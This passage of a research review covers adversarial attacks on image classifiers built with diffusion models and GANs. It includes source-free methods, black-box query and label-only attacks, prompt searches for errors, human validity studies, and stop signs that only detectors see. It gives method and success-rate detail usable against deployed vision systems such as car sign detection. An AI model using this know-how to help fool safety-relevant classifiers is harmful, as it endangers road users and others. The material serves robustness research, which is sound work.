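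In this untargeted form, NatADiff images made with a ResNet-50 surrogate fooled nine classifiers 68.2% of the time on average, compared with 45.7% for plain guidance. These averages include the ResNet-50 itself, which both methods fooled more than 99% of the time. Without it, they fall to 64.3% and 38.9%. Two of the other eight classifiers were adversarially trained, and NatADiff still fooled them 65.3% and 66.8% of the time. In a separate check, 22 people saw the intended object in 91% of cases.

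At μ = 0.2, most of NatADiff's improvement over plain guidance came from the transformations, the repeated denoising and the other changes to the gradient, rather than from the combined prompt. With random wrong labels, plain guidance averaged 39.0%, while NatADiff averaged 52.1% without the combined prompt and 56.8% with it at μ = 0.2. Raising μ to 0.5 lifted the average to 69.5%, but some of the images then showed both objects, or only the wrong one.

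Convincing adversarial images are also harder to generate against some classifiers. When Collins and colleagues used a large vision transformer, ViT-H, as the surrogate and chose wrong labels at random, NatADiff averaged 73.2%. However, the images had visible flaws, which the researchers believe account for part of that figure. They suspect that ViT-H's boundaries between unrelated classes are accurate enough that few convincing images lie near them.

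The extra work makes NatADiff slow. It takes 103 seconds per image, compared with 13.5 seconds for plain guidance and 0.3 seconds for projected gradient descent. The delay rules out few attackers, since someone who wants a single convincing stop sign can wait two minutes, but it matters more to someone who needs thousands of different images.

### Noise alone or a reference image

Papers on diffusion-based attacks often call their images "generated" or "unrestricted" even when the method starts from an existing photograph. An attack is source-free only if it can start from random noise alone.

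VENOM's user types a prompt for what the image should show and names the wrong label the classifier should assign. The method then adds the classifier's gradient during denoising, as AdvDiff does. A separate mode starts from a reference image. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) also starts from noise and treats a reference image as optional. *TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to alter an existing image within a small limit on pixel changes, so it is a perturbation-based attack despite the word "generation" in its title.

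| Method | Can it start from noise alone? | What the attacker adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues' search | Yes | Latent code of a GAN |
| AdvDiff | Yes | Denoising steps and starting noise |
| SD-NAE | Yes | Numerical encoding of the text prompt |
| NatADiff | Yes | Denoising steps, with a prompt that names both classes |
| VENOM | Yes, and it also has a reference mode | Denoising steps, with the gradient switched on and off |
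| ScoreAdv | Yes, with an optional reference | Denoising steps and starting noise |
| TAIGen | No | An existing image, during a few denoising steps |

VENOM's main addition is a switch that turns the gradient off and on. After each step, the program checks whether the unfinished image already fools the classifier. If it does, the program stops adding the gradient and resumes only if later denoising makes the classifier read the image correctly again. VENOM also averages each gradient with earlier ones to keep the direction steady. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues made 2,330 images from noise this way, and 99.2% of them fooled ResNet-50. The images were also far better in quality than AdvDiff's on the same diffusion model, with an FID of 14.5 compared with 34.3, and most of that improvement came from the switch.

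The images worked less well on other classifiers, fooling an Inception network 50.4% of the time and a vision transformer 35.0%. This is to be expected when a method stops altering an image as soon as it fools one classifier, since the image may end up only just across that classifier's boundary. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues explain the gap between VENOM and its rivals differently, saying that competing methods transfer better because they ruin more of their images.

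SD-NAE, which Lin and colleagues published in 2024, adjusts the numbers that encode the text prompt and leaves the denoising steps unchanged. In the VENOM tests, it fooled its target, ResNet-50, 55.2% of the time. It also fooled two networks it had not used to make the images, an Inception network 57.3% of the time and a third kind of network 61.5% of the time. An attack that does no better on its target than on other networks is probably producing images that no longer show the intended object, and Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues judged nearly half of SD-NAE's images invalid.

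ScoreAdv follows AdvDiff closely, pushing the image at each denoising step and adjusting the starting noise. If the user supplies a reference image, ScoreAdv also finds the regions that matter most to the classifier and blends those parts of the reference into the picture at every step. Huang and Tang report success rates of 97.6% against ResNet-50 and 51.2% on average against nine other classifiers, compared with AdvDiff's 49.7% against those nine. These figures appear to describe ScoreAdv with a reference image, because the ImageNet tests used 1,000 validation photographs and the measures of image quality compare the results with existing images. They are therefore little evidence of how well it works from noise alone.

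TAIGen shows what an attacker gains by starting from a source image. It intervenes in only 3 to 20 denoising steps and takes 6.6 to 12 seconds per image. Roy and colleagues used the gradients of one network, VGG, to alter ImageNet photographs, and 70.6% of the results also fooled a ResNet. DiffAttack and ACA, two other diffusion-based attacks, also start from a source image.

The success rate of an attack that starts from noise is hard to interpret, because classifiers get many generated images wrong without any attack. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the names of ImageNet classes and found that ResNet-50 labelled only 40% of the images correctly. Many of the errors came from ambiguous names, such as "drake" and "black widow". They then dropped the names for which ResNet-50 misclassified a test image, leaving 466 of the 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 still got 28% of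 the images generated without adversarial guidance wrong.

A success rate of 30% or 40% on generated images may therefore consist mostly of errors the classifier would make without the attack. When Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues rebuilt AdvDiffuser, another method that adds gradients during denoising, it fooled ResNet-50 only 31.4% of the time. Dai and colleagues had measured 95.4% with their own version, so the result also depends heavily on the implementation. Plain guidance had a success rate of 38.9% on the eight classifiers it had not used, which may also include many errors unrelated to the attack. Collins and colleagues give a baseline error of 5.7%, but for real photographs rather than generated images.

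The same 28% error rate helps an attacker who doesn't need a specific wrong label. The earlier calculation assumed that a classifier errs on 1% of generated images. At 28%, ten independent draws would contain at least one error 96% of the time, without using gradients. Some of those errors would be useless because the generator had drawn the wrong thing or drawn it badly, but the attacker can look at the images and discard those. Guidance is mainly worthwhile when the attacker wants a specific wrong label, or when the classifier rarely misreads images generated without it.

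An attacker could also tamper with the generator in advance by poisoning its training data. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beerens and colleagues did this to a diffusion model so that it produces adversarial images without any guidance. Anyone who used such a model would get images that fool a classifier, whether or not they wanted them. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) extends guidance from ordinary pictures to the distance maps that laser scanners produce.

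## Attacking a classifier without seeing inside it

Companies rarely publish the classifiers they deploy, so attackers usually cannot compute the target's gradients. Instead, they can either compute gradients on a surrogate model and hope the resulting image also fools the target, or send the target many images and use its outputs to decide how to change the next one.

### Why separate classifiers share errors

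If two classifiers give every image the same scores, the same images will fool both, even if their internals differ. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove this and show that changes to one network's internal representation of an image generally do not carry over to the other. They also trained ten networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, varying only the random seed. Pixel changes that fooled some networks worked nearly as well on the rest, while changes to internal layers rarely did. An attacker without a source image may adjust a generator's latent code, but the target still receives an ordinary image, so these attacks can transfer too.

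Goodfellow and colleagues argue that separately trained networks respond alike to images unlike any they were trained on because the networks' scores are close to linear in the input. If so, a change fools a network whenever it is large enough and points roughly along the gradient, so wrong labels cover broad regions of image space rather than isolated pockets. The researchers hypothesized that networks trained for the same task all resemble one linear classifier, with similar weights, and tested this on altered digits that fooled a deep network. When a linear classifier also got such a digit wrong, it gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is far from linear and confident only near stored templates, did so 54.3% of the time. Linearity therefore seems to explain much of the agreement, but not all of it.

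The linear explanation also applies to images far from the training data, where linear scores become more extreme. The linear classifier gave some digit a probability above one half for 59.8% of random noise images, while the radial basis function network did so for none.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the training photographs. Suppose that there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

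E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature helps to predict the label, but a small change to the image can reverse what it indicates. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so classifiers learn non-robust features as well as robust ones. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn similar non-robust features, and an image that exploits them will fool both networks.

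Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph slightly until a standard classifier gave it a different label, then stored it under that label. A photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". People would consider nearly all the labels wrong, yet a new network trained on these photographs did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The invisible changes must therefore have carried real information about cats. In a companion experiment, they kept only the features that an adversarially trained classifier used, and ordinary training on the resulting images produced a fairly robust classifier.

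Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. Non-robust features probably mean something to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a machine would give to adversarial images, and their accuracy was well above chance for most of the images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns connected to visible features from those that are only artefacts of the dataset.

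Some artefacts are easy to see, such as the snow around a shovel. A pattern like this, which predicts the label in the training photographs without being part of the object, is called a shortcut. Networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same shortcuts, which could explain why separately trained networks got the same ImageNet-A photographs wrong. But models that first locate the object still misclassify many of these photographs, so backgrounds are only part of the explanation. Shortcuts are especially useful to a source-free attacker, who can choose the whole scene.

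### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a label c as the set of all images that the network confidently gives that label:

{x ∈ [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}.

D is the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability of c passes 0.9. They then estimate how many independent directions the samples vary in. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

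(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where each λᵢ is the variance along one principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all samples lie on a line and D if they vary equally in every direction.

| Classifier | Pixel values | Dimension of real photographs of a class | Dimension of the perceptual manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 10 | About 3,060 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 10 | About 250 |
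| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | About 20 | Over 130,000 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | About 20 | Over 135,000 |

Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so by this argument a network confidently classifies exponentially many images as "cat" that no person would. For CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, the manifold of images matching a string of gibberish had about the same dimension as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

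A manifold that extends in nearly every direction passes close to any given point. Salvatore and colleagues show this in a simplified model, where the manifold is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional image space and the expected squared distance from a random image includes the term (D − d)/6. With CIFAR-10's dimensions, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. They also measured 18 real networks and found that those that best resisted attack had the lowest-dimensional manifolds, which were also the farthest from random images. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern.

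A small change to an image far from any real photograph can probably make an ordinary classifier confidently assign it to any class. A high score for such an image is therefore very weak evidence that it shows the object. An attacker can also give a realistic synthetic image almost any label with a small change. This fits the earlier finding that guiding a diffusion model with a classifier's gradient often adds only a small perturbation.

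The measurements are less informative about generated images with visible, meaningful differences. Nearly all of the samples looked like noise. The few recognisable animals came only from the most robust networks, and only for labels with unusually low-dimensional manifolds. A good generator produces images that resemble photographs, and this sampling covered very little of that part of image space.

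Dimension also doesn't measure size, since even a tiny ball has full dimension. Random noise varies equally in every direction, so if a network needs only a small change to label noise "cat", the samples will have a high participation ratio because they are still mostly noise. The measured dimension and distance therefore provide overlapping evidence. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to lower the dimension, so whether doing so would make a classifier robust is untested.

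Salvatore and colleagues argue against the linear account because attacks with many small steps beat attacks with one large step, which suggests that a classifier's scores change nonlinearly even over short distances. They also argue that non-robust features cannot explain why robust networks have a lower-dimensional manifold overall, when these networks could simply ignore certain features. But their own account does not explain why two networks choose the same wrong label. The accounts based on shared weights, features or shortcuts do explain this, and all four accounts could be partly right.

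### Making images that transfer

An image often fails to transfer because the attacker has fitted it too closely to the surrogate. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes the attacker as drawing images from the overlap of two probability distributions, one of images that the surrogate gets wrong and one of images that stay close to the original. The images transfer poorly if the target rarely errs in that overlap.

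Attackers can improve an adversarial image's chances of fooling a classifier they cannot see inside by making the image work under varied conditions. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) averages gradients taken at several stages of denoising, on copies with random padding, sizes and brightness. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restricts the changes to coarse structure, such as broad shapes, because earlier studies had found that coarse changes transfer better to other classifiers than fine detail. Both attacks start from a real image, but neither the averaging nor the restriction to coarse structure depends on one.

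The choice of surrogate also affects how well an attack transfers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares which parts of an image different classifiers are sensitive to. Ordinary classifiers had almost no sensitive parts in common with one another or with adversarially trained classifiers, while adversarially trained classifiers were sensitive to similar parts even when their designs differed. Between adversarially trained classifiers, plain projected gradient descent transferred about as well as the strongest specialised method. A company that adopts adversarial training may therefore make its classifier easier to attack using a publicly available robust model as the surrogate.

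Ordinary classifiers are only weakly similar to one another. Gupta and colleagues found strong transfer, but between networks that shared a design and training data. An attacker who knows roughly how the target was built has a considerable advantage.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate its gradient without a surrogate. Let z be a latent code and S(z) the logarithm of the probability that the target gives a chosen wrong label for the image made from z. The attacker picks a random direction u, makes one image from z + ηu and another from z − ηu, where η is a small number, and submits both. If the first scores higher, moving the code along u helps. Repeating this for q random directions gives the estimate

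ĝ = (1 / 2qη) · Σ [S(z + ηuₖ) − S(z − ηuₖ)] · uₖ.

Each term is a direction multiplied by the approximate slope along it. A single term gives little information about the gradient, but when many are added, the parts unrelated to the gradient tend to cancel, and the sum points roughly along the true gradient. The estimate takes 2q queries. The attacker then moves the code a small step and repeats the process.

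Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, put six query methods of this general kind inside a diffusion model. Their attack starts from a real photograph. They run the diffusion process backwards to find a partly noisy code that reproduces the photograph, then denoise the code in five steps. At the start and after each step, they adjust the code using up to 120 queries, for a total of up to 720 per image. The attack aims for whichever wrong label the target classifier currently ranks second.

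They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven classifiers, whose average accuracy was 89.4% without an attack.

| Attack | Queries per image | Average accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| Best transfer method, from Jiang and colleagues | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Score queries | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| Score queries | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| Score queries, also guided toward the runner-up label | About 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |

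With 720 queries, the attack leaves accuracy 5.6 percentage points lower than the best transfer method. With 360, it is less effective than transfer, though its images are still closer to real photographs as measured by FID. Queries also work against adversarially trained classifiers, because the attacker measures the defended model directly. Across four of these classifiers, average accuracy was 9.6% after 720 queries, compared with 16.5% for the best transfer method. Chen and colleagues report automatic measures of image quality but no check that people still recognise the objects.

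### What would work without a photograph

The gradient estimate needs only a code, a generator and a score, so it would work equally well starting from random noise. Alternating between denoising and adjusting the code would work equally well too, and AdvDiff already does this with true gradients. An attacker who generates an image already has its code, so they don't need the step that recovers a code from a photograph.

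The simplest source-free version would generate a synthetic photograph, return to the code from five steps before the end of generation, and attack from there. This would again take 720 queries. However, the last few steps mostly settle fine detail, so the result would be a slightly altered synthetic image, with the same weakness to defences that remove small changes.

To change the object or the scene, the attacker would have to intervene earlier in the denoising. Chen and colleagues used a 20-step process, and at the same rate, adjusting every step would take 21 × 120 = 2,520 queries. The early estimates would also be unreliable, as AdvDiff's early gradients are. Chen and colleagues helped preserve the photograph's content by bounding each change to the code and guiding the denoising to reproduce the photograph. Without a photograph, the attacker has to rely on the prompt to preserve content,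 or on a penalty like the one in Song and colleagues' GAN search. The success rates Chen and colleagues reported therefore may not hold for images made from noise.

A source-free attacker has the advantage of choosing which generated image to start from. Classifiers misclassify many generated images even without an attack, so the attacker can generate a batch, submit each image once, and use the remaining queries on the one that came closest to fooling the classifier.

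### When the target returns only a label

An attacker who sees only the classifier's predicted label has no gradient to follow. One established approach starts from an image of another class and moves it toward the original photograph, keeping it just on the wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary. Chen and colleagues ran a version of this inside their diffusion model. ResNet-50's accuracy was 37.9% when the attack used 360 queries and 45.2% when it used 7,200. The extra queries made the attack less effective because they brought the images so close to the boundary that many reverted to the correct label when saved as ordinary image files.

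Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, avoid this by redrawing more of the image. They add noise to a photograph's code, trying up to 50 random patterns, and submit a rough one-step preview of the image each would produce to the classifier. When the classifier mislabels a preview, they make small random changes to the noise, keeping only those that bring the image closer to the original without restoring the correct label. They then fully denoise the code and, if the classifier labels the finished image correctly, repeat the process with less noise.

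The attack took about 1,000 queries per image and fooled ResNet-50 with 96.8% of the images. The same images fooled three other classifiers 59.5% of the time on average. A label-only attack on pixels, with 20,000 queries, fooled ResNet-50 93.0% of the time but the others only 8.2%, so using a generator considerably improved transfer to other classifiers.

The search succeeded more often when it could replace more of the photograph. In a test without the random nudges, Wang and Cullina capped the noise at 30% of the full schedule, and the search found an adversarial image for 5.6% of photographs. When they raised the cap to 60%, it found one for 97.3%. At 100%, almost nothing of the photograph would remain, so the search would amount to generating images from noise and keeping those the target misclassifies, which needs no source image.

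A few label queries can also make up for imperfect transfer. Classifiers still correctly labeled an average of 34.3% of the images that NatADiff, the one source-free method in Chen and colleagues' comparison, made without any queries. If each image failed independently, three images would all fail only 4% of the time (0.343³), so three queries would usually be enough to find one that works. But failures will cluster, because some objects and some targets are harder than others. Even so, for an attacker who will accept any wrong label, this takes far fewer queries than the 720 on a single image.

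### Evolving codes and searching prompts

The evolutionary search that Nguyen and colleagues used to make fooling images also works on latent codes. After each round, the attacker draws new codes near those whose images scored best. DeepMasterPrints, published in 2018 by Philip Bontrager and colleagues, is a well-known early example. They trained a GAN on fingerprints and evolved its latent codes to find synthetic prints that each matched many different people. The target was a fingerprint matcher, not a classifier with a fixed list of labels, but the search needed neither a source image nor gradients.

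Evolution is a slow way to fool a classifier when the attacker has its gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues added a single gradient step to random noise and got a CIFAR-10 classifier to return the label they wanted 75.3% of the time on average. If the attacker has to estimate the gradient, evolution and gradient-based attacks differ little, because the formula for the estimate ĝ comes from natural evolution strategies, a family of methods that use a whole population of trials to choose the next move.

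The attacker can also adjust the prompt's numerical encoding. In one variant, Chen and colleagues used score differences to adjust both this encoding and the image's code. The adjusted encoding need not correspond to any words. With 60 extra trials per step, this variant cut accuracy by a further 5.9 to 24.6 percentage points, depending on the query method, and raised FID by at most 0.7. Adjusting the prompt encoding alone was much less effective and left ResNet-50's accuracy at 67.9%.

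An attacker can search over ordinary words for systematic errors, which are descriptions that the classifier repeatedly gets wrong. The attacker lists objects, backgrounds, viewpoints and weather, generates several images for each combination, and records how often the target errs. Shortcuts should appear as combinations with high error rates, and some prompts yield false stop signs. Testing 200 prompts with ten images each takes 2,000 queries, fewer than Chen and colleagues' attack needs for three images. A prompt that works can then produce any number of different images. The search also avoids sending a long run of near-identical pictures, which the service could detect.

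With only ten images per prompt, some prompts will look promising by luck. Suppose the classifier errs on 28% of images for every prompt, the rate that Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues found for ResNet-50. The chance that at least one of 200 prompts produces eight or more errors in ten images is then about 17%. The attacker therefore has to retest the best prompts on new images. The attacker also has to look at the images, since a prompt can score well because the generator's images don't match it.

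## Checking that people read the image as the attacker claims

Suppose an attacker prompts a generator for a burger and the classifier labels the result "banana". The classifier may have mislabeled a burger, but the generator may also have drawn a banana, in which case the label is right, or something nobody can name. An attack program counts all three as successes because it compares the label only with the prompt, so a person has to look at the image to tell which case occurred.

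### Valid success

Let yᵢ be the label that the attacker intended for image xᵢ, and let f(xᵢ) and o(xᵢ) again be the labels that the classifier and people give it. The attack success rate is usually the share of N images for which f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ. The valid success rate also requires people to agree with the attacker:

(number of images with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and o(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N.

In a targeted attack, f(xᵢ) must also be the chosen wrong label.

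The figures in this worked example come from *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024). The researchers evolved the latent codes of several generators until a classifier changed its answer, then asked 364 people what the images showed. Two people judged each image and could reject it as invalid. Every search with a GAN or a diffusion model started from a random code whose image the classifier had labelled as intended. The table gives the results for the diffusion model with the larger of two search steps. Its last column applies the same proportions to an attack with a reported success rate of 95%.

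| Intended image | Images the classifier got wrong | Recognisable to people | Given the intended label | A reported 95% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 | 82% |
| Teddy bear | 87 | 82 | 46 | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 classes | 87 | 54 | 37 | 40% |
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 | 13% |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |

For teddy bears, the calculation is 95% × 46/87 ≈ 50%. Of the 41 images that failed, 36 had flipped labels, meaning that people recognised the image as something other than what the attacker intended. With handwritten digits, the more common problem was that people did not agree that the image showed a digit at all.

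A careful attacker would probably get better proportions than these. Maryam and colleagues used an old version of Stable Diffusion and let it follow the prompt only loosely during the search, with a guidance strength of 1.4, compared with 7.5 in NatADiff. Their search also had no term to protect the intended label. When they used a GAN, 42 of 96 handwritten digits (44%) kept the intended label. Song and colleagues penalised codes whose images a second classifier no longer recognised as the intended digit, and more than 85% of their digits kept the label. The penalty may explain only part of the difference, because the two experiments also used different generators and classifiers.

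### Why checking the generator is not enough

People have to check the images counted as successful attacks, because checking a random sample of the generator's output can overstate how many of those attacks are valid. Selecting images whose labels don't match the prompt picks out the generator's errors as well as the classifier's. Suppose an attacker requests 1,000 images of burgers, and 950 show burgers while 50 show something else. If the classifier mislabels 2% of the burgers and labels everything else correctly, the attacker counts 19 + 50 = 69 successes. Only 28% of these are valid, even though 95% of all the images match the prompt.

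An automatic check before the attack has a similar weakness. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) add unusual companions and settings to captions such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and generate an image from each. An object detector discards images in which it cannot find the dragonfly. When seven people checked 699 images made without this filter, they disagreed with the detector on 178. The detector had rejected 99 that contained the object and accepted 79 that did not. The method then keeps the passing image that a surrogate classifier gets most wrong, which probably favours images the detector wrongly accepted.

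### Asking people for a label

The usual check is to have people vote on what each image shows. Song and colleagues tested their five-person vote on real handwritten digits, and the majority was correct 99.6% of the time. That test shows how much of any later disagreement over adversarial images comes from careless workers rather than from the images.

ImageNet has too many classes to list, so researchers give people a short list of options. Maryam and colleagues listed the intended class, the eight wrong labels the classifier gave most often, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". Such a list can suggest the answer, since someone who reads "teddy bear" may accept a brown shape they would not have called that unprompted. In *VLTest* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, annotators decided on the right answer before they saw the model's output. Two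 people judged each case, a third settled disagreements, and a case counted as rejected if no two agreed.

Sivakumar and colleagues also let people answer that they saw both the intended object and the one the classifier named. This option matters for methods such as NatADiff, which deliberately mix features of two classes. If a picture shows both a tiger and a roll of toilet paper, the classifier makes no clear mistake by naming either one.

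Recognising an image, giving it the intended label and finding it realistic are separate judgements. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that an altered picture of a dog can look very unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. They had 220 people judge images from five tools that produce test cases for classifiers. One tool, Sinvad, which changes latent codes, was supposed to produce house numbers showing a 5. People accepted 90% of its images as house numbers but saw a 5 in only 9% of those. Across the five tools, an average of 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label.

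*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from random noise. It also measures ambiguity as the share of images for which people answer "Unsure". A high share suggests that the images make no sense even to people, so the classifier's errors on them reveal little.

Language models that accept images could replace some of this labour. *EquiSteer* (2026) reports that GPT-4o agreed with people at least 97.8% of the time about gender and glasses in 600 ordinary generated faces. People agreed with CLIP only about 50% to 55% of the time on a harder task, sorting the faces into five racial categories. But nobody had selected these faces to fool a model. Adversarial images that fool one model often fool others, so the judging model may make the same mistake as the target, and the program would then discard a valid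 attack or accept an invalid one.

### Whether people can spot the synthetic image

A second kind of test measures whether an image looks real. In the paired test by Song and colleagues, when the target was the Raghunathan classifier, people picked out the generated digit 76.8% of the time and the heavily perturbed one 92.9% of the time. For the Kolter and Wong classifier, the figures were 78.2% and 87.6%.

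These percentages include lucky guesses, so they overstate how often people noticed which image was synthetic. If people noticed it in a share d of pairs and guessed in the rest, they would be right in d + (1 − d)/2 of all pairs. A score of 76.8% then corresponds to d = 54%, and 92.9% to d = 86%. By this estimate, nearly half of the generated digits passed as real even beside a genuine one. However, small grey digits contain little detail that could show an image is synthetic.

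*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025, since revised) reports the largest test on photographs. Its 346 participants each rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Earlier studies had often claimed that people could not see the changes, but failing to find a difference does not establish that, because a study that is too small can miss a real difference. Fazlija and colleagues therefore tested whether the data could rule out a gap of more than 0.2 points between the average ratings of real and altered images. The data could not rule out such a gap for any of the six attacks.

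| Attack | Classifier fooled | Average rating, altered images | Average rating, real images | Altered images flagged by GPT-4o | Points on automatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29% | 17 |
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89% | 21 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61% | 11 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 89% | 21 |
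| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90% | 19 |
| Natural Color Fool (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 95% | 31 |

Even AdvPP, the most convincing attack, left a gap of 1.1 points, more than five times the tolerance. It also fooled the classifier least often, while the most effective attack was the easiest to spot. The same methods might produce more convincing images against an ordinary classifier, because the target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which forces an attacker to make larger changes. People who rated AdvPP and ACA images took about 23 minutes to complete the study, compared with 18 or 19 for the other participants. They also gave real photographs lower scores, apparently because the convincing fakes made them doubt real pictures too.

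All six attacks alter real photographs, and the formal definition in *SCOOTER* excludes attacks without a reference image, so the results don't show how people would judge source-free images. Such images might look better, because the generator doesn't have to preserve an original, or worse, because every part is synthetic. ACA is the closest of the six to a source-free attack, since its images only vaguely resemble the photographs they start from. People noticed the abstract objects and sparse backgrounds in its images.

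There seems to be no study of this size on source-free attacks. Maryam and colleagues had slightly more participants and included images made from random codes, but they asked what the images showed, not whether they looked real. Weissl and colleagues asked about realism and report that people rated their images up to 90% more realistic than those of two rival methods. This compares the generators but doesn't show whether people would mistake any of the images for photographs.

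### Why automatic scores are weak evidence

Many papers report automatic quality scores instead of human judgements. The most common, FID, doesn't use the labels of individual images. If a generator produced a banana for every burger prompt and an equally good burger for every banana prompt, the FID of the combined set would stay the same.

Automatic scores are also poor predictors of what looks real to people. Fazlija and colleagues ranked the six attacks on eight automatic measures and added up the points (last column of the table). Natural Color Fool came first, although people found its images the least convincing, and AdvPP came second to last. They then tested 15 measures that compare each altered image with its original. The best, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with human ratings. These 15 measures can't be used on source-free attacks, which have no original to compare with.

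Programs that check whether an image belongs to the classifier's domain wrongly reject some images and wrongly accept others. Riccio and Tonella tested two of these validators, which flag images that a small generator, trained on the same data as the classifier, cannot reconstruct well. The validators agreed with people 78% of the time. They rejected about two-thirds of the handwritten digits from a tool that brightens or covers parts of the picture, although people could read them. They also accepted every ImageNet picture from Sinvad, while people accepted only 60% of the ones that people agreed on. Neither validator checks the label, so a clear 3 passes even if the attacker asked for a 5.

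GPT-4o is a cheap first filter. Using it to rate a full set of 2,966 images would have cost about $4.90, compared with about £215 for a human study of one attack. But GPT-4o flagged only 29% of AdvPP's images, its worst result on any attack, and people also found AdvPP the hardest attack to spot.

### How realistic an attack has to be

An attack can succeed even when people can tell that the image is synthetic. If nobody looks at the image, as when someone unlocks a stolen phone, even meaningless static will do. People who receive a spammer's picture only have to understand the offer, and a driver who understands a stop sign may not care that its lettering looks odd. The image must look real when a viewer has to believe it is genuine, for example when a radiologist reviews a forged scan or a guard checks a disguise.

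Viewing time also matters. Participants in *SCOOTER* spent about ten seconds on each image and were told to look for modifications. A moderator or driver who glances at an image without that warning will probably miss flaws that the participants caught. But a glance also makes it easier to misread the object, so people who label images at leisure may recognize more attack images than drivers would on the road. A fair test would show each image for as long as the real viewer would see it.

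The evidence that people can spot adversarial images therefore weakens the claim that the attacks are invisible more than the claim that they are a threat. The ratings are also averages over all the images an attack produced, and an attacker can look through them and send only the best one. If half of the images that fool the classifier show the intended object, the attacker has to inspect about two for each usable one. That takes a few seconds for a single stop sign, but someone who needs 10,000 different images would have to inspect about 20,000, or trust an automatic filter with the faults described above.

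## Road signs and automated driving

An image wrongly labeled as a road sign does harm only if the car acts on the label. For the attack to work, the attacker has to print the generated image and put it where a car's camera can capture it from far enough away and in enough light. The car's software then has to find the image in the scene, label it as a sign, keep that label for several frames, accept it even if it conflicts with the map or other sensor data, and brake in response.

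Most driving systems find signs with a detector, a model that draws boxes around the objects in a picture and gives each box a label and a score. Some then pass the contents of the box to a separate sign classifier. An attack could produce a missed sign, which is a manufactured stop sign that the car fails to recognise, or a false sign, which the car takes for a stop sign but people do not. Road tests of generated images have mostly aimed for false signs. A false sign is a kind of fooling image, although people can often say what it shows.

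### Stop signs that only a detector sees

The simplest way to make a false sign is to ask an image generator for a strange one, such as a "blue stop sign". Sato, Yue and colleagues found in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (2023) that detectors often label the resulting picture as a stop sign, although most people do not. They call this the Natural Denoising Diffusion (NDD) attack. It needs no gradients, no queries to the detector and no source image.

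Sato and colleagues wrote prompts that kept the words "stop sign" but changed the sign's shape, colour, text or pattern, alone or in combination. Three diffusion models made 50 images for each combination. They ran five detectors on the images and counted every image in which a detector found a stop sign with a score of at least 0.5. They also showed some of the DeepFloyd IF images to 82 people.

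| Changed feature | Example | Detected, DALL-E 2 | Detected, Stable Diffusion 2 | Detected, DeepFloyd IF | People who saw a stop sign, DeepFloyd IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stop sign | 95% | 74% | 98% | 56% |
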